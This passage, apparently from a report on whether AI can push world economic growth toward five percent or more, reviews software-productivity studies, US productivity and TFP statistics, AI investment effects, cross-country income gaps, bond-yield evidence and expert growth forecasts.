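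In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked developers' output from code to finished software. They matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, with similar developers from a year earlier. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40 percent. Agents that write code alongside the developer raised it by 140 percent, and agents that work on their own raised it by 180 percent. But the number of projects rose by only 50 percent, and releases of finished software by 30 percent.

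This study was not randomised either, and developers tend to adopt new tools when they are busy. Demirer and colleagues checked for this with two non-AI tools. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23 percent, far less than the AI agents did. The 30 percent rise in releases is less certain than the rise in commits, because few developers publish releases regularly.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy. The estimate comes from a deliberately simple model fitted only to the oldest tools, so it is suggestive at best. In four large app stores, the number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not.

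The forecast depends heavily on whether productivity is measured by commits or releases. Software is about 2 percent of American output. If releases are the measure, a 30 percent rise in releases per developer means that each release takes 23 percent less labour, and Hulten's theorem gives a gain of at most 0.5 percent of output. With commits, the gain would be 1.3 percent. Spread over ten years, these gains would add 0.05 and 0.13 percentage points to annual growth.

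The two studies disagree about why the gains grow. Demirer and colleagues find that the effect of Claude Code, an AI programming agent, rose when better models came out, and they credit the models. A study by He and colleagues finds that gains rise with each developer's accumulated use, but it cannot separate this from the effect of better models, which came out in the same months. If better models are the cause, forecasts based on the 2023 experiments are already out of date.

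Randomised trials, which avoid the bias that arises when developers choose whether to use AI, have given mixed results for programmers. In a trial at three technology companies, a coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent, with larger gains for less-experienced developers, according to MIT Sloan. In a 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer with AI. Both trials tested older tools than those in use during the last months of He and colleagues' data.

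### Trials in other kinds of work

Outside software, Arnon's survey of studies lists a trial in which management consultants with GPT-4 completed 12 percent more tasks and worked 25 percent faster. They did worse with AI on a task chosen to be beyond its abilities. In another trial, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a person or with an AI voice agent. People still made the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 17 to 18 percent more likely to start the job and to stay in it for the first month.

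These gains are real, but each concerns a single task. Eleanor Dillon and colleagues (2025) ran a broader trial with more than 7,000 office workers at 66 firms, giving a random half access to an AI assistant in their email, meeting and writing software. Regular users spent two fewer hours a week on email, but the researchers found no change in the amount or kind of other work they did. Two hours is 5 percent of a 40-hour week, but saving them raises output only if people use the time to produce something.

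Few trials measure a firm's results. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser and found no average effect on revenue and profits. Owners who had been doing well gained about 15 percent, and those who had been doing badly lost about 8 percent. One trial with a 2023 model cannot settle what AI will do for poor countries, but it does not support the assumption that savings measured in American offices will carry over.

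### What the method leaves out

Acemoglu acknowledges that his calculation omits several ways AI could raise productivity, such as improving work that machines already do or creating new tasks. He also leaves out changes to the process of science because he thinks large advances there are unlikely within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that he excludes the most important effects and still claims to estimate AI's impact on the whole economy. This is a fair objection to that claim, but the calculation is still useful for the effects it covers. New tasks can also raise GDP while reducing welfare. In one of Acemoglu's examples, AI used for things like manipulative advertising raises GDP by 2 percent and lowers welfare by 0.72 percent.

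Timing causes errors in the other direction, because an experiment that hands people a finished tool leaves out most of the output lost during adoption. Retraining staff and reorganising around a new technology take workers away from producing output that is counted in GDP. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) describes the resulting J-curve, in which measured productivity growth first falls and later rises.

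The largest omission from these forecasts is research. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with the light bulb, which raised output once as it spread and then stopped adding to growth. Technologies such as the dynamo and the microscope had longer-lasting effects because they led to further inventions. Forecasts that use Hulten's theorem with fixed savings assume a one-time gain like the light bulb's, so they leave out the later gains from improving machines that Jones and Tonetti found in past automation.

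Evidence on AI in research is thin. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6 percent. The difference in output may arise because productive scientists are quicker to adopt AI, and a paper, like a code commit, is not a finished product. However, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased after the AI system AlphaFold2 predicted the shapes of proteins.

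These omissions mean the method cannot test explosive growth. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, point out that the low forecasts cover only recent models such as GPT-4, while the high ones assume machines that match people at nearly everything. In Acemoglu's formula, the share of tasks and the saving on each are fixed numbers that cannot exceed 100 percent, so the result is always finite and usually small. In models of explosive growth, extra output pays for more machines and research, which raise both numbers further. The forecast of 0.07 points assumes this feedback is absent, so it cannot be used as evidence against it.

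Large gains in experiments are weak evidence for explosive growth. A trial compares people with and without a tool while the rest of the economy stays the same, so even a tenfold gain on one task would not show whether other tasks limit total output. To test for feedback, economists would have to measure whether AI's share of tasks keeps growing and whether the gains shorten the time to the next improvement in AI, and they cannot measure either in a six-month trial of one model.

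## Output and productivity statistics since 2023

If AI saved as much time across the whole economy as it does in trials, the effect would start to appear in national statistics. The United States is the best place to look because its firms are at the technological frontier and were quick to try AI. American output per hour has grown faster in recent years than it did in the 2010s, but total output is growing no faster than its average since 1987, and economists can trace little of the productivity gain to AI.

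### American productivity in recent years

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, roughly half its pace in the boom of 1995–2004, according to Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026). Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.2 percent a year. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives an annualised rate of 3.6 percent for the third quarter of 2026, but quarterly rates fluctuate a lot, and productivity rose 2.1 percent over the year to that quarter.

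Workers produce more per hour if they get more equipment, if skilled people work a larger share of the hours, or if total factor productivity (TFP) rises. The table gives average annual percentage growth in American private business outside farming, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

| | 1990–2000 | 2000–07 | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
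| Labour productivity | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| TFP | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Hours worked | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Output | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Productivity is growing faster than it did from 2007 to 2019, but no faster than in the 1990s and more slowly than from 2000 to 2007. Growth in both labour productivity and total factor productivity (TFP) slowed in 2025, while more firms adopted AI. Labour productivity grew 2.2 percent that year, of which TFP contributed 0.8 percentage points, additional capital 0.9 and a more skilled workforce 0.4.

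World growth is measured by total output rather than output per hour. Output in this part of the American economy has grown by 2.7 percent a year since 2019, compared with 2.9 percent since 1987, because slow growth in hours worked has offset the gain in productivity. The IMF forecasts that the whole American economy will grow by 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027.

Private business outside farming produces about three quarters of American GDP, so the 0.7-point rise in its labour productivity growth adds about half a point to GDP growth. If every country had the same improvement with no offsetting loss of hours worked, world growth would rise by about a quarter of the two points it needs to reach five percent.

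### Revisions, recessions and the mix of workers

Revisions are often nearly as large as the change in growth that economists are trying to detect. Early in 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its figures for hours worked in every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025 and did not change its output figures. That raised productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year, so this revision accounts for 0.2 points of the 0.7-point acceleration. The estimate of productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 then fell from 0.8 to 0.3 percent between the first and second releases, according to Quartz (2026), and the estimate for the second quarter rose from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) also raised its estimate of 2024 TFP growth in private business from 1.3 to 1.5 percent, and by March 2026 the estimate was 1.6 percent.

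Claims based on early figures are therefore unreliable. In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, who had studied AI in customer service, estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the previous decade's average of 1.4 percent. Slashdot's *Where's The Evidence That AI Increases Productivity?* quotes his argument, which relied on strong GDP growth and new payroll data that lowered the job count by 403,000. The official figure published a month later was 2.2 percent.

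The choice of starting year matters because of the business cycle. American TFP rose by 3.9 percent in 2021, fell by 1.1 percent in 2022, and then rose by 1.6, 1.5 and 0.8 percent in the next three years, according to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). Growth averaged 1.3 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, which looks like a revival, but including 2022 lowers the average to 0.7 percent, similar to the 2010s.

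Much of the swing in productivity after 2020 came from changes in who was working. When restaurants close and software firms stay open, average output per hour rises even if no individual worker becomes more productive. The Bureau's measure of this effect, labour composition, rose by 2.8 percent in 2020 and fell by 0.8 percent in 2021. Its growth has since settled at about 0.6 percent a year, so it does not explain the recent improvement. Uncounted workers might explain a little. If the statistics include immigrants' output but miss their hours, an increase in their number raises measured productivity.

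Firms can also get more output from the same staff and machines by working them harder. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version of TFP that removes this effect. According to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* (Luck, 2026), it rose by just 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity rose by about 2.5 percent. The adjustment is an estimate and one year of data is noisy, but these figures don't support the idea that firms have become much better at using their staff and machines.

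In the San Francisco Fed letter *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026) compare labor productivity and TFP over a longer period and find no strong evidence of a lasting change. They think workers have better tools but the economy has not yet made the broader gains that TFP captures. They are still cautiously optimistic because the data were similarly mixed in the early years of the 1990s boom. Economists noticed that boom well after it began, and the same could happen now.

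### How much of the improvement is AI?

The information and communication industries produced more in the third quarter of 2025 with fewer employees, and Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics concluded that AI was making a large contribution (Fortune, 2026). But these industries also sell AI, and demand for their products is booming. A company that rents out computing power can double its sales without hiring many people, whether or not its own staff use AI.

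Evidence from other industries is less encouraging. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that productivity grew faster in industries that adopted more AI, but that a small group of industries accounts for most of the national gain since 2022 and AI adoption explains little of the change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity News Releases* (2026) report that in 2025 labour productivity rose in 35 of 46 trade industries but only 15 of 30 selected service industries and 41 of 85 in manufacturing and mining. Retail and farming led TFP growth in 2024, and neither is an obvious place to use generative AI.

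Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI has had a small effect on national productivity and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. Adoption is growing fast, but most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) that AI may have added about half a percentage point to American productivity in total since 2019. That is less than 0.1 points a year, about the size of Acemoglu's forecast for TFP. Furman nevertheless expects labour productivity growth to settle at around 2.5 percent, up from 1.5, because he thinks only about a tenth of firms have learned to use AI well. He thinks most of the others have barely started, and some are less productive for now because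 they spend extra hours learning to use AI without yet producing more. He doesn't expect the 10 percent growth that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Yicai that none of the productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 came from total factor productivity (TFP), and that TFP has been falling in 2026. In the official series, however, TFP accounts for half of the growth in 2024. His view is closer to the series adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and machines.

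### AI as demand and as supply

AI can raise output through demand and through supply. Building data centres employs builders, electricians and chip makers, which raises output while construction continues, even if nobody ever uses the computers. This demand effect has been the larger of the two so far, and it has little to do with productivity. The supply effect is the extra output that people can produce with the computers once they are running.

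To calculate GDP, statisticians add consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, and subtract imports. Suppose an American company builds a data centre for $10 billion, including $6 billion of imported equipment. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports rise by $6 billion, so American GDP rises by $4 billion.

Estimates of how much AI investment contributes to American growth differ widely, partly because some subtract imports and others do not. Furman calculated, without subtracting imports, that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only about 4 percent of GDP. Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs subtracted imports and put the contribution of AI investment to growth in 2025 at close to zero. The IMF also expects the large import content to offset AI's boost to American growth,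 according to Business Standard (2026).

For the world as a whole, imports cancel out because one country's imports are another's exports. A chip that an American company buys from Taiwan adds to Taiwan's GDP but not, at the time of purchase, to America's. World output therefore rises by the full value of the equipment, less the value of whatever the same engineers and factories would otherwise have made. That deduction may be large. Carollo and colleagues find that prices have risen for memory chips and other data-centre inputs, which suggests that suppliers are struggling to expand.

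As a source of demand, investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If the world spends the same amount on data centres every year, building them adds nothing to growth. For demand alone to add two percentage points to world growth at market exchange rates, annual spending on AI would have to rise by about $2.4 trillion in the first year and by slightly more in each year after that. No investment boom could continue on that scale for ten years unless the finished computers earned money, which depends on how much they add to what the economy can produce.

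In October 2026 the IMF said it "remains to be seen" whether demand for AI will become a "positive supply shock" by making productivity grow faster, Business Standard reports. For now, it said, the boom is adding to inflation and financial risk. In the IMF's scenario of faster adoption and investment, world output would be 0.6 percent higher by 2029 than in its main forecast. That is about 0.2 points of extra growth a year, a tenth of the increase needed to reach five percent. If the productivity gains failed to appear, investment and share prices would fall, and world output would be 1.1 percent lower by 2028.

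### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

A small effect today does not rule out a large one later, because accelerating growth starts slowly. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, therefore looked for its early signs in "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" (2021). He started from the standard way of splitting up growth:

output growth = TFP growth + (capital's share × capital growth) + (labour's share × labour growth)

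Capital normally grows faster than labour. If machines can easily replace people (an elasticity of substitution above one), capital's share of income rises as it becomes more plentiful. Output growth then speeds up because the faster-growing input gets more weight, and higher output allows still more investment in capital. Wage growth should rise too, because each worker has more and more machinery.

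Nordhaus checked whether American data showed these signs. He also tested whether spending was shifting towards information goods as they became cheaper. Most of the tests came out negative. Capital's share of income had been rising, and information capital was a growing part of total capital, but at that pace a singularity was still at least a century away.

His main tests can be repeated with the Bureau's figures.

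| Sign of approaching singularity | Recent American data | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| TFP growth rises | 1.0 percent a year in 2019–25, 0.6 in 2007–19, 1.3 in 2000–07 | No clear trend |
| Capital grows faster | 2.6 percent a year in 2019–25, 2.4 in 2007–19, 4.7 in 1990–2000 | No |
| Capital outgrows output | Output per unit of capital rose 0.1 percent a year in 2019–25, after falling 0.7 percent a year in 1990–2007 | No |
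| Capital's share of income rises | Labour's share was 53.0 percent in late 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947 | Yes |
| Information capital takes over | Software, research and computing equipment supplied about 70 percent of capital growth in 2024, up from 63 percent in 2019 | Weakly |
| Wages grow faster | Real hourly pay rose 1.0 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 | No |

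Nordhaus found the same pattern. Information capital added 1.9 points to capital growth in both years, and its share rose only because other investment slowed.

Labour's share of income has fallen substantially. It averaged roughly 64 percent from 1947 to 2000 and has since fallen by about 0.4 points a year. At that pace it would take more than a century to reach zero. A lower labour share also adds very little to growth at present. Capital grew 1.6 points faster than labour in 2025, so moving ten points of income from labour to capital would have raised output growth by only 0.16 points. Higher profit margins could also reduce labour's share without machines replacing workers.

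These tests are weaker for the most recent period because detailed capital data stop in 2024, and the Bureau's preliminary figure for 2025 uses only six broad types of asset. If the data-centre boom is changing the growth of capital, the revised figures for 2025 and 2026 should show it. The early sign would be capital growing well over 3 percent a year for several years while output per unit of capital falls.

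### A narrower base for world growth

The boom in AI hardware has helped a small number of countries. The IMF calculates that 32 economies now account for 95 percent of world growth, down from 54 in April 2026. Taiwan and South Korea supply almost two thirds of the additional computing hardware traded, and the United States and China accounted for more than 75 percent of net AI-related imports in 2025. Business Standard lists South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand among the suppliers whose forecasts the IMF has raised. Germany benefits through its chemical industry. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) had already described AI demand as helping countries in the technology supply chain.

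The number of economies that together account for 95 percent of world growth fell from 54 to 32 in six months, but much of the fall may be an arithmetic effect of recessions in a few countries. The war in the Middle East has pushed Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates into recession. These countries produce roughly 3 percent of world output, and their contractions take about 0.2 points off world growth, so the other economies must add about 3.3 points for the total to reach 3.1. The largest contributors now reach 95 percent of the total after supplying only about 88 percent of the growth in the countries that are growing, and many small economies drop out of the count. The number could rise again quickly if the Gulf recovers.

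Global Times (2026) reports that the IMF describes growth as shifting between countries according to their exposure to the energy shock and to AI demand. Countries that import energy and sell nothing to the AI industry, including many low-income ones, are hurt by the shock and do not benefit from the demand.

Catch-up has slowed as a result. Total output grew 2.5 points faster in emerging economies than in advanced ones in 2025, but the IMF forecasts a difference of only 1.6 points for 2026. After allowing for population growth, emerging economies would close about 0.65 percent of the logarithmic income gap this year, half the 2025 rate. The forecasts for 2027 imply growth of about 4.4 percent again in emerging economies and 1.8 percent in advanced ones, which would restore the earlier rate of catch-up. So far the war has slowed convergence more than AI has.

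### Will AI narrow or widen income gaps?

IMF economists mostly expect AI to widen the gaps between rich and poor countries. Mauro Cazzaniga and colleagues estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies, 40 percent in emerging ones and 26 percent in low-income countries, where more people work in farming or street trading. Poor countries have a smaller share of jobs at risk, but also a smaller share that could benefit. The IMF also scores countries on how prepared they are for AI, using measures of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, and rich countries score much higher.

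In 2025, Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues at the IMF modeled AI's effect on the world economy using countries' exposure to AI, their preparedness for it, and their access to chips and data. They found that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparation in poor countries narrowed the gap but did not close it. The result depends heavily on assuming that a country's present infrastructure and skills will limit its use of a technology that people can reach through a cheap phone.

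Low wages are another obstacle. An AI subscription at $20 a month pays for itself if it saves half an hour of work that costs $40 an hour, but at $2 an hour it has to save ten hours. Cheap labour also attracts many foreign factories and call centres to poor countries. In a 2020 IMF model by Cristian Alonso and colleagues, robots that replace workers draw investment towards rich countries, where they save more because wages are higher. Incomes then diverge even though every country can use the same machines.

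The case that AI will narrow the gap between rich and poor countries rests on the scarcity of expertise in poor ones. Sub-Saharan Africa has fewer than three doctors for every 10,000 people, while rich countries have more than 35. An AI system that gives competent medical advice may save a Swiss patient a short wait, but in a village without a doctor it may be the only advice available. The same applies to agronomists, engineers and good teachers. If expertise is what poor countries lack most, a technology that makes it almost free should help them more than it helps rich countries.

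In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported on nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians who had an AI assistant made 16 percent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 percent fewer in treatment. However, patients did not report a significantly better recovery, and OpenAI has an interest in the result. Kenyan business owners who got an AI adviser had no average gain in profits either. Better advice helps less when a clinic lacks drugs or a farmer cannot afford fertiliser, and such shortages hold back poor economies.

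Use of generative AI is unequal across countries, but less so than income. Microsoft estimated that about 25 percent of working-age people in richer countries used it in the second half of 2025, compared with 14 percent in the rest of the world. In Anthropic's 2025 usage records, countries with 1 percent higher income per person used Claude about 0.7 percent more per person. Earlier technologies, such as electricity and the telephone, took decades to get this close to equal use. The number of users is a poor measure of output, however, because a student's homework question and a bank's automated call centre can both count as use.

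Whether AI raises growth more in advanced or emerging economies matters a great deal for the poorest countries but little for world growth. If AI added one point a year to growth in advanced economies and half a point in emerging ones, roughly the ratio in Cerutti and colleagues' model, world growth would rise by 0.7 points and the emerging group's convergence rate would fall from 1.3 to about 0.9 percent a year. If the gains were reversed, world growth would rise by 0.8 points and the convergence rate would rise to about 1.7 percent.

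## What markets and forecasters expect

Output statistics can't show an acceleration that hasn't begun, but people already act on what they think is coming. Investors lend money for thirty years at fixed rates, and economists and company leaders publish growth forecasts. Their expectations are evidence because they may know things that statisticians have not yet measured. These expectations are weaker evidence when the forecaster has nothing at stake, has something to sell, or has never seen the kind of event being forecast.

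### Why fast growth should raise interest rates

People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have little reason to save now, and some will want to borrow against their future income. If many people think this way, lenders become scarce and the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) rises. The Ramsey rule, named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey, puts this in a formula:

r = ρ + θ × g

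Here r is the real interest rate and g is growth in consumption per person. ρ is impatience, the return people would demand even if they never got richer. θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If θ is 1, someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much, and if θ is 2, a quarter as much.

The table assumes that ρ is 1 percent, that consumption grows as fast as output, and that population grows at today's rate. It compounds the terms because adding them is inaccurate at 30 percent. All figures are in percent a year.

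| World growth | Growth per person | Real interest rate if θ = 1 | Real interest rate if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (2025) | 2.6 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 9.5 |
| 30 | 28.8 | 30 | 68 |

Five percent growth would therefore raise real interest rates by 1.5 to 3 percentage points, and 30 percent growth would raise them by 26 to 61 points. The rates in the first row are higher than actual ones because the formula leaves out the extra saving people do when the future is uncertain, so the differences between rows are more useful than the levels.

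Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) applied this reasoning to AI in *AGI and the EMH*. The efficient market hypothesis (EMH) holds that prices already reflect what investors know. They added that a risk of human extinction would raise real interest rates, as expected fast growth does, because people save less for a future they may not live to see. Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year debt were low, so investors either thought transformative AI was unlikely in that time or were badly wrong about it.

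Their academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), derives the same prediction from standard asset-pricing models. Its June 2026 revision also compares countries and finds that medium-term real interest rates were higher where people expected more growth and where growth turned out higher. Earlier studies, many of which used short-term rates, had found a weak or even negative link between real rates and growth.

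Real yields on long-term American government bonds look ordinary. At the end of 2025, inflation-protected Treasury bonds yielded about 1.9 percent over ten years and 2.6 percent over thirty. If θ is 1, the thirty-year yield corresponds to growth of 1.6 percent per person a year, close to the American average since 1973.

The thirty-year real yield rose by about three percentage points in four years, from slightly below zero at the end of 2021. With θ at 2, that is as much as a move to five percent world growth would require, but AI is unlikely to have caused most of the increase. The Federal Reserve raised rates to fight inflation and stopped buying bonds, and the government borrowed heavily. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that each extra percentage point of federal debt relative to GDP raises interest rates by about 0.02 points. Debt rose by about 20 points of GDP between 2019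 and 2025, which would add about 0.4 points to rates.

A low yield also rules out less than it seems to. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance that growth explodes well before a thirty-year bond matures, and expect ordinary growth otherwise. In an explosion the bond's fixed payment would be worth almost nothing to its owner, so the bond is worth at most 10 percent less today. Spread over thirty years, that adds only about 0.35 points to the yield:

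rise in yield = −ln(1 − p) / T

where p is the probability and T the years to maturity. A 50 percent chance would add up to 2.3 points, which would leave very little of the 2.6 percent for everything else. For five percent growth the effect is smaller still. A 10 percent chance that world growth averages five percent over the next decade would raise ten-year yields by roughly 0.15 to 0.25 points, which nobody could pick out among the other movements. Present yields are therefore fairly good evidence that investors don't think explosive growth is likely within twenty years, and almost no evidence about a one-in-ten chance of it.

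### How bonds moved when new AI models came out

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, avoided the problem of levels by looking at changes in Treasury yields. They identified 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model, and tracked yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after. By the Ramsey rule, good news about AI should have raised yields, but they fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

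To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates, keeping the same number of dates in each year. Over a window of 15 trading days on either side, the real falls were larger than nearly all the random ones (a p-value of 0.04 after allowing for the number of bonds tested). Over 30 days the result was weaker (a p-value of 0.13). They also sorted the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict events. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner, and showed no significant change around the 13 after which they expected it later.

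Thirty dates is a small sample, and more than half of them fall in 2025, when the windows overlap. One of the dates, the release of GPT-4, came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. But dropping any single date leaves the results much the same, so the pattern probably isn't due to one event.

The fall is hard to explain. Taken literally, a simple version of the Ramsey model implies that each release cut expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year if θ is 2, or cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the cuts to growth would add up to about 1.5 percentage points a year, nearly all of the usual growth in US output per person. Andrews and Farboodi see these numbers as a reason to consider other models.

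One alternative is that AI makes some people much richer and others poorer. If AI gains go to shareholders while other savers fear for their wages, those savers buy more safe bonds and yields fall, even as total growth rises. In a model of this kind by the economist Caleb Maresca, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) used different but also reasonable assumptions and found the opposite. In that model, interest rates rise well before the technology arrives, because households expect a share of AI labour in proportion to their wealth.

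Faster growth might also make it easier for the American government to pay its debts, which would make its bonds safer. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* gives this and precautionary saving as reasons for rates to fall, though PIMCO manages bond funds and gains when investors like bonds. The price of insurance against an American default showed no clear pattern around the AI model releases, which is some evidence against this explanation. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models, which companies keep to themselves, and rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download.

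Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings new kinds of goods rather than more of the old ones, rich people still have something to save for, and yields need not rise much.

Markets may also react slowly. American share prices kept rising until 19 February 2020, weeks after the Chinese government had locked down Wuhan. Betting on explosive growth is also unusually unattractive. A trader could borrow for thirty years at a fixed rate and repay the loan from a far larger income, but would already be rich by the time the profit came, or dead if the outcome was bad. A fund manager who bets too early loses clients while waiting.

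Given these objections, the interest-rate evidence deserves modest weight. It counts against the view that investors as a group are confident of very fast growth soon, but it can't distinguish three percent growth from five.

### What economists and forecasters say when asked

Surveys avoid the problem of inferring beliefs from prices. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most detailed one between October 2025 and February 2026, and *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (staff at AI companies and policy researchers), 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public.

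Respondents forecast average yearly growth in American GDP for 2025–29 and 2045–49, both unconditionally and assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, "AI systems surpass humans in most cognitive and physical tasks", at a cost and reliability no worse than a person's. The organisers told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that firms might still be slow to use it. The table gives median forecasts in percent a year, with the medians of respondents' own 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets.

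| Group | 2025–29, no conditions | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, no conditions | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 (1.2–5.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 (1.0–7.0) |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 (2.3–9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 (2.0–6.0) | 2.5 | 4.0 (1.0–7.0) |
| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 (2.5–7.1) |

The unconditional forecasts are close to recent American growth, partly because economists gave the rapid scenario only a 14 percent chance and superforecasters 12.6 percent. Even so, the economists' forecast of 2.5 percent growth for 2025–29 is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compare it with.

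These figures are for the United States, but the ten-year test is about the world. Rapid AI adds 1.0 percentage point to growth in the late 2040s in the economists' forecasts and 2.3 points in the AI experts'. If every country gained as much on top of the 2.1 percent that Guillemette projects for the early 2040s, the world would grow by 3.1 or 4.4 percent a year, still short of five.

In the rapid scenario, the upper tails of the forecasts do exceed 5 percent. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts into one distribution, which gave a one in ten chance of American growth above 6.4 percent in 2025–29 and the same chance of growth above 8.4 percent in 2045–49. The AI experts' 90th percentile hit the 10 percent cap that the researchers had placed on extreme answers. Some scepticism about these tails is warranted. Even without assuming any scenario, the pooled economists' forecasts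 gave a one in ten chance of growth above 4.6 percent in 2025–29. Growth in 2025 was only about 2 percent, so the other four years would have to average more than 5 percent.

The economists expected so little from such capable machines mainly because they thought adoption would be slow, as it was with electricity and the personal computer. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought that unrest or a mass exit from work could reduce output in the rapid scenario.

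O'Neill and colleagues trace the gap between high and low growth forecasts to different assumptions about AI, but the survey suggests this is only part of the explanation. Even when told to assume the same AI capabilities, economists and AI experts gave growth forecasts for the late 2040s that differed by nearly two percentage points. Karger and colleagues find that economists disagree among themselves more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it will arrive.

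The scenario's wording also matters a great deal. In it, machines outperform people at most tasks, whereas the models that predict explosive growth generally require machines to do nearly all of them. Erdil and Besiroglu, who assume AI that can broadly replace human labour, put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50 percent. No group's median in the survey is close to 30 percent growth, but respondents were not asked about full automation.

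Only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the list of famous names. Reweighting for experience and region changed the results little, but it can't correct for an unusual interest in AI among those who took part.

Forecasts for the world as a whole are scarcer. Metaculus has a question on when world output will first exceed its previous peak by 30 percent in a single year, but it had only 144 participants by June 2026, compared with more than 1,900 for its question on general AI. The median forecast date for general AI moved from 2062 to 2032 between 2020 and April 2026, which makes it a poor basis for a growth forecast.

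### What AI leaders predict

People who run AI companies give much higher numbers. In a 2025 interview with Axios, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a possible world in which the economy grows by 10 percent a year and a fifth of people have no job. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he called 20 percent annual growth in developing countries a dream scenario. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2025 that the real benchmark for AI was world growth of 10 percent, though he did not predict it. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company and sells robots, wrote in December 2025 that double-digit growth was 12 to 18 months away and that triple-digit growth was possible in about five years.

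Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went furthest in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and that growth of 30 percent a year or more could follow, though he acknowledged that regulation and social resistance might hold GDP back.

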